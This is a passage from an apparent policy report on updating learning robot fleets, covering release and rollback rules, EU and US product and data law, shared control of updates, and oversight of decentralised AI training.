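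The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but failures with a common cause are not. A trial could run for 300,000 hours before any robot encounters a coned-off ramp, and then seven robots could fail at the same ramp in one night. Engineers should count encounters with each known hazard as well as hours. Showing that robots fail at fewer than one in 1,000 closed ramps takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and 3,000 visits to the same ramp provide little more evidence than one visit.

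Less serious events give faster warning because they happen more often. Suppose robots brake hard to avoid someone once every 100 hours. In 1% of the fleet, the operator expects eight such events a day. If a new version doubles the rate, five days will bring about 80 events instead of 40, which is very unlikely to be chance. The increase shows that something has changed, but not how many extra injuries to expect. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the new version is safer, because a version that never detected people would also brake less.

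### Stopping a release and undoing it

Before a release begins, the operator should decide what will halt it, because people who have spent months on an update will find reasons to continue. One serious failure should be enough to halt it. For hard braking, the rule might be to stop if the 100 robots record 18 or more events in a day. If the true rate is still eight a day, chance alone will trigger this rule about once in 600 days. If the rate has doubled, the rule has a 34% chance of stopping the release on any given day and about a 95% chance of stopping it within a week.

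Each stage must also last long enough for reports to arrive. A robot's sensors can report hard braking within minutes, but a pedestrian's complaint may take a week to reach an engineer. In the school-bus case, Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, recorded the first known event on 22 September, and identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more common. A stage that ended after three days without an event, or that ran during the school holidays, would not have helped.

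When a rule is triggered, the robots with the new version need to return to the old one, a step known as *rollback*. If they have deleted the old version, each must download 6 gigabytes, which takes 40 minutes at 20 megabits a second. A robot that keeps both versions can switch back when it receives a short command. The robot should check that the command comes from the operator, wait until it is standing still, and confirm that the old version starts properly.

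Returning to the old version is not always safe, because it may lack the repair for another fault and other software on the robot may have changed since. Engineers should therefore test the rollback on a few robots before every release. Sometimes restricting what a robot does will be better than running either version unrestricted. For example, a robot whose policy for ramps may be faulty can keep delivering to buildings without ramps.

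Some robots will be offline and miss the command. The operator can set a time limit after which a robot that has not heard from the coordinator stops using a new version. But if the coordinator's servers fail for longer than the limit, every robot stops, and the precaution has created a common-cause failure. It would be safer for robots to slow down and return to base, and for each to have a different time limit.

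### What a robot does when nobody answers

A robot without a connection needs a *safe state*, a condition it can reach and hold without help. Stopping in place is often the wrong choice. The passengers in Wuhan were in cars that had stopped on elevated roads, and a delivery robot that stops halfway across a street may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The delivery robot should be able to finish crossing, move out of the way and wait, using only the policy and maps it carries.

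A request for help must also have a default answer. If nobody replies within, say, 30 seconds, the robot takes the cautious option it could have taken without help. Staff then deal first with robots that are blocking an entrance or another robot.

Robots also shouldn't all restart together. If 2,000 robots request instructions in the first second after the network returns, they will create the same queue again. Random delays spread over half an hour would reduce the load to an average of just over one request a second. The operator can test all this by deliberately disconnecting a few robots, then a whole site, on an ordinary working day.

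### Laws for products that keep changing

Safety law traditionally deals with products that the maker tests once and then sells. European and American rules now allow for later changes in several ways, most of which depend on whether the maker planned the change.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 requires providers of these continually learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. A fleet may well contain such loops if it trains on the behavior of people who have adapted to it.

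These duties do not yet apply to the imagined fleet in December 2026. Under the Act as passed, they were to start in August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive applies, and it has no rules specific to machine learning. The new Regulation requires an independent body to assess machinery in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker must also log each version of safety software it installs and keep that record for five years after the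 upload.

It is unclear how far this reaches. A policy that trains in a data centre and stays fixed on the robot until the next release might not count as self-evolving, even though the fleet keeps learning. Putting speed and distance limits in separate, fixed software is safer, and it also gives the operator a better case that the learned part performs no safety function. A change that the manufacturer did not plan can still count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes that change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

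Cars have had rules on updates for longer. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing software updates. They must check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, get further approval. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation covers road vehicles, so it usually won't apply to a small robot on the pavement.

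The United States does not apply the UN rule, and federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. Waymo could therefore finish installing its school-bus fix in every car on 17 November 2025, before it decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. Federal regulators can investigate afterwards, as they are now doing, and a state can restrict a permit, but neither has to approve each update in advance.

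American rules for medical devices offer a closer model for a learning fleet. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one follows the agreed method and passes its tests.

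A plan for the delivery robots might allow monthly retraining on new recordings, with fixed limits on speed and force, a fixed set of tests and a trial on 10% of the fleet. Training the robots to use stairs or carry heavier loads would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment. The medical rules don't cover delivery robots, but the plan could support an assessment under the EU rules once those rules apply.

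A plan does not remove liability if an approved change hurts someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects that arise later from updates it controls, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective.

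## Settling who owns the learning and who can command the machines

A manufacturer may be liable for the updates it controls, but it isn't always obvious who controls what. The companies that make and operate a robot, the customer whose building it works in and a government may each have some power over it. "Control" can mean at least seven powers.

Suppose one company makes the 10,000 delivery robots in the imagined fleet, another operates them, and the customers own the sites.

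| Power | Who could hold it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting recordings | The maker or operator, or a site owner that keeps them on its own server | The holder decides what anyone else can train on |
| Training on them | Usually the maker, but also an operator or large site with its own engineers | The trainer decides how much each site's experience counts |
| Holding the weights | The maker, or an operator or site with a licensed copy | The robots can keep working if the maker closes |
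| Choosing the objective | The maker or operator, within limits set by the state | The holder decides how to weigh fast deliveries against pedestrians' convenience |
| Pushing updates | The maker, unless the operator or site must approve them | The holder can change how every robot behaves overnight |
| Sending commands to the motors | The operator's remote staff, and the maker if its servers can reach the robots | One stolen password could move many robots |
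| Switching robots off | Any of them, with the state acting through permits | Dangerous robots are easier to stop, and so is a useful service |

The power to push software updates matters most, because whoever has it can usually gain the other powers. An update can make the robots upload more recordings, pursue a different objective or accept commands from a new source. If the maker can install whatever it likes, an operator's exclusive right to steer the robots depends on the maker choosing to respect it. An off switch is independent of updates only if it cuts power to the motors without going through the software.

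A state rarely needs a technical connection. California's freeway ban on Waymo worked without one, because the company needs permits to operate.

### Why nobody can measure a site's share

Recordings of one hospital's doors and ramps help train a robot policy that other hospitals will use. Stapp explains in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* (2026) that such data blends into the shared model, with no straightforward way to measure one site's contribution or make the model unlearn it.

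Training the policy again without a site can understate what that site contributed if another site taught the policy the same thing. Suppose sites A and B have the same unusual door. The policy completes 90% of deliveries if it has learned from one or both sites, and 80% if it has learned from neither. Leaving out just one site doesn't change the completion rate, so each seems to contribute nothing, although together they add ten percentage points.

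The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, gives each site the average of what it adds across every order in which the sites could join. A and B each add ten points if they join first and nothing if they join second, so each gets five points. However, an exact calculation needs a separately trained policy for every combination of sites. Ten sites have 1,024 combinations, and for 500 sites the number has 151 digits.

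Engineers can approximate the answer with fewer training runs, but one site's effect may be too small to detect. If a site raises the success rate from 97% to 97.1%, the operator needs at least 220,000 attempts with each version to distinguish the gain from chance. Testing 500 versions, each missing one site, would occupy the whole fleet for about three months at the phone-packaging rate.

A contract can avoid this problem by basing payment on something both sides can count, such as hours of recording. The price will be somewhat arbitrary, but the customer can check the bill.

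### The case for pooling and the case for refusing

Vendors argue that pooling improves the product for everyone, so that providers and customers "all get smarter", as the National Law Review puts it. The 96-robot study partly supports them. Both of its eight-robot groups ended up with worse policies than they started with, so a hospital with eight robots could be worse off if it insisted on a policy that learns only from its own experience.

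Vendors also have reason to worry about customers who use the shared model but contribute nothing. Suppose allowing training costs each of 500 sites €3,000 a year in lost commercial advantage, and each site's data saves every site €20 a year. If everyone contributes, each site saves €10,000 and gains €7,000 overall. But a site that withholds its data avoids the €3,000 cost and gives up only €20 of savings. If every site withholds its data for this reason, they all lose the €7,000 gain. A vendor can prevent this by charging more to customers who refuse to contribute.

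The trade-off changes if the sites compete with one another. *Who owns the experience your AI learns?* (Neely, 2026) discusses Path Robotics, a maker of welding robots that credits data from individual customers' welding cells for improvements across its fleet. A customer may become more productive while its lead over rivals shrinks. If a firm spent ten years learning to weld a difficult alloy, its competitors may soon be able to rent that skill.

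A hospital loses little by pooling data from its delivery robots, because it doesn't compete for patients on how well its robots open doors. A factory may lose a lot, because its robots' movements can be a trade secret. It could allow training on how the robots move around the building but not on what they do at the workbench.

### What the contract should settle

Stapp recommends separate terms for source data, training, site-specific models and use of the running system. Permission to use recordings "to improve our services" would probably let a vendor train a model and sell it to the customer's competitors. A narrower permission could name the models, the purpose and an end date. Vague wording can hurt either side. Morgan Lewis (2024) points out that a claim to everything "resulting from use of the model" might cover later insights and analyses. It also suggests that when the customer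 owns the output, the vendor should make clear that the vendor may independently produce similar output for others. Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Robotics* advises customers to settle who owns derivatives as well as the original data.

A contract for a site-specific model should cover more than ownership. If the maker trains a 60-megabyte adapter for one hospital, the hospital can't run it without the 6-gigabyte policy it modifies. The adapter may also stop working properly when the maker replaces that policy. The hospital therefore needs the right to keep a copy of the original policy, or a promise that the maker will retrain the adapter for each new version.

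The customer will want to keep its robots working after the contract ends. Stapp recommends perpetual licences and rights to the documentation of site-specific settings. The vendor can stop collecting data, delete the recordings and leave them out of future training, but it can't easily remove their effect on the model's weights. A vendor that promises to return the data "and anything derived from it" therefore probably can't keep that promise. It would be more honest to list the recordings it will delete and say that the weights will stay as they are.

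Stapp finds that large buyers now negotiate directly over training rights and model ownership. A shop with two robots is more likely to receive a standard contract.

### What the EU Data Act gives a user

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to the *user* of a connected product, meaning whoever owns it, has a temporary contractual right to use it or receives a related digital service. In the imagined fleet, the user is the operator. A hospital that only lets the robots in is probably not a user, so the Act may give it no right to the recordings of its own corridors. Privacy law separately protects the people recorded.

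The operator can ask the maker for the data the robots generate. The maker must provide it free of charge, in machine-readable form, at the same quality as its own, and in real time where relevant and feasible. The operator can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repairer, though not to the largest online platforms. Makers can limit access to protect safety or trade secrets, and Loyens & Loeff note that the duties generally don't cover products from micro and small enterprises. Hannes Snellman's *Business to consumer and business to business data sharing* lists the information users must receive before signing, including how long the contract lasts and who holds any trade secrets in the data.

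The Act also allows the maker to use non-personal data only under a contract with the user, so the maker needs the operator's agreement before training on it. Even then, the maker may not use the data to "derive insights" about the user's production methods in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position. This comes close to protecting the welding firm, but it is unclear whether training a policy that absorbs a welding technique counts as deriving insights about it under the Act.

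The operator's right of access covers the data but not the trained model's weights. Recital 15, which DATUREX reproduces, excludes information that someone infers from the data through additional investment, particularly with proprietary algorithms. Hogan Lovells explain that lawmakers repeatedly revised the line between processed and derived data, and finally left it to this recital. The right probably covers labelled joint positions and almost certainly excludes a trained policy. The operator may use the data to develop a rival service for the same robots, but not a competing robot.

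Training on the robot itself could weaken even the operator's right to the data, because the Act covers only data that the maker has or can easily obtain. If the robots delete their recordings after training and send only updates, the operator may have little data left to request.

The law may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks in the text of the Act. One would let makers refuse access for another reason, the risk that trade secrets reach countries that protect them less well.

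### American cases on cars, tractors and models

The United States has no comparable federal law, so its rules come mostly from individual cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations and selling them without proper consent. An FTC order from January 2026 bars the company from giving location or driving data to consumer-reporting agencies for five years. The company must also generally get drivers' express consent before collecting data from their cars.

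In January 2025, the FTC and two states sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it made its full repair software available only to authorised dealers. A farmer who owns a tractor outright may therefore still need a dealer to fix it. Stapp argues that the Data Act and FTC settlements affect who can access data but often leave the model under the vendor's control.

In other cases, the FTC has ordered the deletion of the model itself. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures, because the company had misled those users. A company that agreed to let its data be used for training and later regretted it would have a much weaker case for deletion.

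A connection that gives people access to a machine's data can also let them send it commands. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law giving owners and independent workshops access to the data that cars transmit. Federal safety regulators told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, warning that attackers could use the open connection to interfere with steering or brakes. Two months later, the regulators accepted a version that uses short-range wireless, which requires anyone connecting to be near the car. A fleet's operator can reduce this risk by letting customers read data through a connection that cannot carry commands.

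### Testing a bus inside a mountain

Ruter, which told Fortune (2025) that it runs half of Norway's public transport, tested two electric buses in 2025. Its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* compares a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong with a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* describes the test site as an isolated mountain environment.

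The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, but Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection reached the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that someone could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. According to Bus-News, the cameras on both buses were offline, so they could not send pictures.

Yutong replied that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as control, since cutting the power would stop a bus without steering it. The tests showed that a connection existed but did not show Yutong stopping a bus. ScandAsia reports that the transport company stressed the lack of evidence of misuse.

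Cases involving other machines show more clearly what remote access can do. In 2010, a former employee of a Texas car dealer disabled more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns, using a system meant for dealing with overdue borrowers. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machines from a dealer in Ukraine but could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist insults through the machines' speakers.

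A larger breach followed in 2026. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a remote actor who gained unauthorised access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, through a flaw that exposed camera feeds and room maps. The incident does not show that a maker or a government planned the breach.

An insider was responsible for the misuse in Texas, and outside hackers carried out the vacuum-cleaner attacks. Buying robots from a friendly country would not have prevented either. No foreign government is known to have stopped a fleet, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a government would have reason to save that ability for a crisis.

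### American rules on foreign vehicles and robots

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on the possibility of misuse with a rule in January 2025. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* summarises the rule, which rests on the concern that Chinese or Russian companies "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access". From model year 2027, makers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected vehicles in the United States, and other makers may not sell vehicles there with Chinese or Russian companies' software for connectivity or automated driving. Restrictions on connectivity hardware follow from model year 2030. Hogan Lovells add that makers under Chinese or Russian control may not run commercial self-driving services in the United States.

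Brown (2026), in *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, reports that the rule bars Polestar, a Swedish brand with Chinese owners, from selling new cars in the United States starting with model year 2027, though existing customers will keep access to servicing. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing a Lincoln model built in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

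However, the rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it would not apply to a full-size city bus like the one tested in Norway. It also leaves out most farm, construction and mining equipment, according to Mondaq. Congress may go further. Vimal (2026), in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, reported on 4 December 2026 that members of both parties had agreed on a draft bill, not yet law, that would also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea.

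On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added new foreign-produced ground robots to a list of equipment that cannot receive the authorisation most electronic devices need for sale. The FCC's notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), cites the risks of surveillance and of someone being able to "remotely commandeer the robots". The Department of War can exempt models. An FCC fact sheet (2026) confirms that people may keep using existing robots and shops may keep selling models authorised earlier.

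The rule covers pavement delivery robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), so it applies to the imagined fleet. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Commercially available off-the-shelf products are exempt from the parts test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

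The rule's definition of a robot mentions AI model weights, but whether a robot is covered depends entirely on where its hardware comes from. A robot built in Ohio could run weights trained in Beijing and take updates from a server there without counting as foreign-produced. An American company's robot built in Japan would need an exemption even if nobody outside the United States could send it a command. Officials can check a factory more easily than software that changes every month, which is a practical argument for the rule. But the rule regulates the powers in the table only indirectly. It also protects American manufacturers, and the Foundation for American Innovation openly welcomes it as industrial policy. China has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoid robots, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*.

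The rule could also slow a fleet's learning. Without a waiver, even a security patch for an older foreign-produced robot would have broken the FCC's rules. The waiver lasts until at least January 2029 and covers software updates that reduce harm to consumers, but not hardware changes. An update that makes robots brake earlier for pedestrians should qualify, but one that only speeds up deliveries might not.

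European law focuses more on a machine's security than on where it was built. From 2027, connected machines will have to be secure when they leave the factory (Ciupek, 2026, *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet*). This would help protect machines from hackers wherever they were built, but would do less to stop a manufacturer from misusing access it is supposed to have.

### Ways to share control

Customers and governments can also move particular powers away from the maker without banning its products.

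| Arrangement | Power it moves | Where people have tried it | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust or cooperative | Deciding who may train on the data | Dutch farming | The weights and updates |
| Joint release keys | Approving updates | The internet's address system | Training and proposing updates |
| Local override | Refusing updates and cutting off remote commands | Norwegian buses | The weights and training |
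| Escrow | Holding the weights after an agreed event | Business software | Everything until that event |
| Open weights | Holding the weights permanently | Pretrained robot policies | Updates to its own robots |

Members of a data cooperative decide together who may use their data, while in a data trust, independent trustees decide for them. A site with one five-hundredth of the recordings has little bargaining power, but 200 such sites together could withhold 40% of the recordings. JoinData, a Dutch cooperative, lets farmers control which companies receive data from their farms. Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs proposed a trust for data collected in a new district of Toronto, but abandoned the whole project in 2020, before the trust was tested. Competing sites would also need to check that bargaining together does not break competition law.

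*Joint release keys* require several parties to sign an update before a robot will install it. The internet's address system protects its main signing key in this way, and at least three of seven keyholders must take part before anyone can use it. Suppose each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key. If these events are independent, the risks are:

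| Signatures required | Release delayed by an absence | Thief able to sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signatures to release a new version looks best for a fleet, with the maker, the operator and an independent tester each holding one key. The maker and operator could still release an unsafe version together, so the tester would have no veto. In an emergency, one signature should be enough to restrict what the robots do, and lifting the restriction should require two. Ordinary updates must not be able to change the software that checks the signatures, or the maker could remove it. Uptane, a security framework for car updates, requires two separately signed records, but a carmaker that controls both still decides alone.

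A local override works even if the maker objects. The Norwegian transport company can disconnect a Yutong bus by removing its SIM card. It also plans to add firewalls and delay incoming updates so it can inspect them, according to Novinite's *Shock Test in Norway*. Inspection is less useful for a learned policy, because nobody can read 6 gigabytes of weights and see how a robot will behave. The delay would have to be long enough to test the new version on a real robot, and it would hold up urgent fixes too. Updating all 10,000 robots by cable, as with the VDL bus, would take 5,000 hours of work per release if each took half an hour.

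In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the maker goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. The collapse of the carmaker Fisker in 2024 showed the need for this protection. A leasing company that had agreed to buy about 3,000 of its cars learned that Fisker could not simply move the cars to another company's servers. For a learning fleet, the deposit must include the latest weights, the training software and the keys that make robots accept an update. A year-old copy could bring back faults that the maker has since repaired.

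Open weights let anyone get a copy of a model. Operators can download all three pretrained policies that Duan and colleagues tested and adapt them without asking their makers. But open weights don't help if a robot accepts only software signed by its manufacturer. The release is also permanent, so a maker that later finds a dangerous fault can update its own robots but can't recall copies that other people are running.

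In the imagined fleet, a site owner most needs an off switch on each robot and the right to refuse training on its recordings. Neither requires a copy of the weights. The operator needs an escrow agreement and one of the release keys, because the operator's whole business stops if the maker disappears or installs a bad update. The maker could still train one policy for everyone, but it would need another keyholder's agreement before changing what 10,000 robots do.

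## Overseeing training spread over many sites and countries

A government must know who controls a system before it can require them to share that control. The developers of the most capable AI models may be abroad, and the models themselves are files that anyone can copy. Governments have therefore looked for a part of training they can observe from outside, and several have chosen computing power.

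Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for this choice. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can use export controls to keep the best chips from particular buyers. Computing is easy to measure because arithmetic operations can be counted. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* compares to the needs of 80,000 households. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, tracking sites of several gigawatts is straightforward.

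The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights would exceed this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The United States also required reports above a threshold under an October 2023 executive order, which it revoked in January 2025.

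Both governments relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari notes that neither had an independent technical way to check them. A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so raising the threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would offset only about 20 months of growth.

### What ordinary networks change

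Most of the world's AI chips have always been spread over many sites. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Large sites were still a useful sign of large training runs, because chips far apart could not exchange data fast enough to train one model together.

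Training methods that exchange less data, and less often, weaken the link between the size of a training run and the size of each site. A run may be very large while each site looks ordinary and has records only of its own part. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on models trained over the internet staying far behind the leading ones.

### One company or many strangers

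Training spread over many sites is easier to oversee when one company is linking its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a firm could build smaller sites near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and run them as a single cluster. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several sites. The eight regional centres suggested for the imagined fleet would work the same way.

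National borders make such a run harder to stop. Suppose three of the eight centres are in the European Union. European authorities could inspect and shut down those three, but a system like Decoupled DiLoCo would keep training at the other five. To end the run, they would need an order that binds the company itself, which is realistic if the company has staff, property or customers in Europe.

A network of volunteers or paid strangers may have no such company behind it.

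| | One company linking its own sites | A network of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the run | The company | The organiser, if there is one |
| Who can inspect it | The company, and authorities where it has sites or offices | Anyone, for whatever the network publishes, but perhaps nobody for the complete weights |
| Who can stop it | The company, or a government with power over it | The organiser, if the run needs its servers, and otherwise only the participants by leaving |

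Holding each participant responsible would make little sense if they only lent a graphics card that processed a few layers of a model, because they may have no way of knowing what the finished model can do.

So far, even the most open networks have had organisers. In the run that *Agora* describes, 330 contributed computers trained a model over 40 days, joining and leaving as their owners wished. But the paper acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized". The company behind it, Pluralis Research, ran the program that admitted each computer and assigned it a section of the model. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights, so the company could have ended the run by switching them off.

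Pluralis wants later versions to work without a central organiser. It also wants to make the complete weights impossible to extract, so that the model's commercial value stays with the contributors. An inspector could then query the finished model but could not copy it for testing.

*Covenant-72B* let anyone with suitable hardware join, but a program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones to include in each round. The updates also passed through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. An authority that wanted to interrupt the run could therefore have started with the validator or the storage.

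It was less clear who controlled the underlying network. The developer, Covenant AI, had used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, but left in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused the co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network. The company also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to its project. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said a co-founder had no power to suspend payments and denied forcing the company out.

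If Covenant AI was right, a regulator could have addressed an order to one person, though that order might have achieved nothing if Steeves was right. An order to Covenant AI might not have ended the work either. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the same part of the network continuing under a new name and planning a model of a trillion weights.

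### How large the open networks have become

The table compares three training runs over the internet with Marin, an open project that trains on donated chips. Each run's total computation is estimated roughly, at six operations per weight per token. *Agora*'s model is called Pluralis-8B.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |
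| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Marin | 535 billion, of which 23 billion work on each token | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as Grok 4. The computing used in these runs had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the networks running them will gather enough chips to do so this decade.

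The runs of 2026 do not show that the twentyfold growth has continued. Covenant-72B, announced in March, used an amount of compute within the range that Epoch AI had already given for the largest earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B, described in July, is much smaller. Leading models have grown since Grok 4, so the gap between them and these runs may now be wider. The announced trillion-weight model would be a large step up, but the announcement is not evidence that the model has been finished. If it used every weight on every token and trained on as little text as Covenant-72B, it would need only two-thirds of the compute set as the EU's threshold.

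Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but scored lower on several common-sense tests. This is a good result for a model trained on about half as much text, but Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

A network could cross the EU's threshold long before it catches up with the leading models. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much computation to reach it, which is about one year's growth at the earlier rate. Epoch AI also considers Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At that project's peak speed, a network could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the threshold. The figure for training a model would probably be lower, because training is a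 different kind of work from simulating proteins.

### Who gains from wider access

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. Their first concern is that it could spread powerful capabilities to many more people, especially if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so.

For now, published weights spread capabilities much faster than these networks do. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Anyone who wants a capable model can download a far better one than any network has trained from scratch. Networks may matter sooner for improving downloaded models than for training new ones. Learning by trial and error suits slow connections because most of the computers only generate attempts. INTELLECT-2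 used more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-weight model further in this way.

The second concern is that authorities might be unable to shut a model down. Nobody can recall published weights, but serving a model to many users still takes data centres, which authorities can find. A network that both trained and ran a model without a central organiser would remove that point of control too. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training network in 2025, although several projects were aiming for one. They also expect large companies to stay ahead, because large companies can adopt any training method that works and can afford more chips.

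The people building the networks see concentration of computing power as the greater danger. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, argue that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier of AI, and that independent projects depend on scarce money and other people's infrastructure. They acknowledge that computing is useful to regulators because it is concentrated, but they still want to spread it out. Their method gives each part of a model its own training goal, so a participant needs enough memory for only one part. Their longest test over the public internet used three computers and a small model, so it shows that the parts can be trained in different places but provides little evidence about whether the method could compete with a large laboratory.

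Control of a training run can stay concentrated even when many participants supply the computing. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few households could afford, and the validator decided whose work counted. Still, Covenant AI published the finished weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, including people who took no part in the training.

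A project can also be open without being decentralised. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run whose code, experiments and training logs are published as it proceeds. Outsiders can inspect it more easily than most commercial runs, and a named organisation can stop it. But it depends on chips donated by a foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife, so the worry about relying on a few rich backers still applies.

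Privacy is the other possible gain. Kryś and colleagues suggest that owners of car data or security-camera recordings might allow training that leaves the data where it is, and that countries could cooperate without sending data across borders. Covenant-72B's design would make this difficult. Every participant could download the others' updates, and updates can reveal the data used to compute them. The validator also detected cheating by testing whether an update improved the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. This test required access to the text, which the validator would not have for private data such as a hospital's recordings.

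### What governments could require

Duties on developers work well when regulators can identify the developer. When a network trains a model, the law could place these duties on whoever publishes the training software and sets the objective, although that person may later leave. Duties on *deployers*, the organisations that put a model to use, are more dependable because regulators can locate an organisation such as a hospital or delivery company. A deployer can test what a model does even if it doesn't know how the network trained it.

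Governments could also register large computing sites and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Cloud companies already record chips, hours and power for billing. In cooperative data centres, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. That still produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time, it will flag about 9 or 10 of the training runs and 50 other jobs. A register would work poorly for networks like *Agora*'s, which mostly used consumer graphics cards, because it would have to include everyone who bought the same card to play games.

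Records kept by the chips would work at sites of any size. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and a regulator would need counters that reveal tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had begun in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The networks would already have caught up by then if Epoch AI's growth rates had held. The records would also let someone see how every owner uses their chips, which many supporters of decentralisation would object to.

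The most direct way to stop a run that continues in five centres after Europe closes three would be for countries to agree to enforce one another's orders to stop. Researchers have proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These remain proposals, and Ansari finds that the technical checks a treaty would need most are the least developed.

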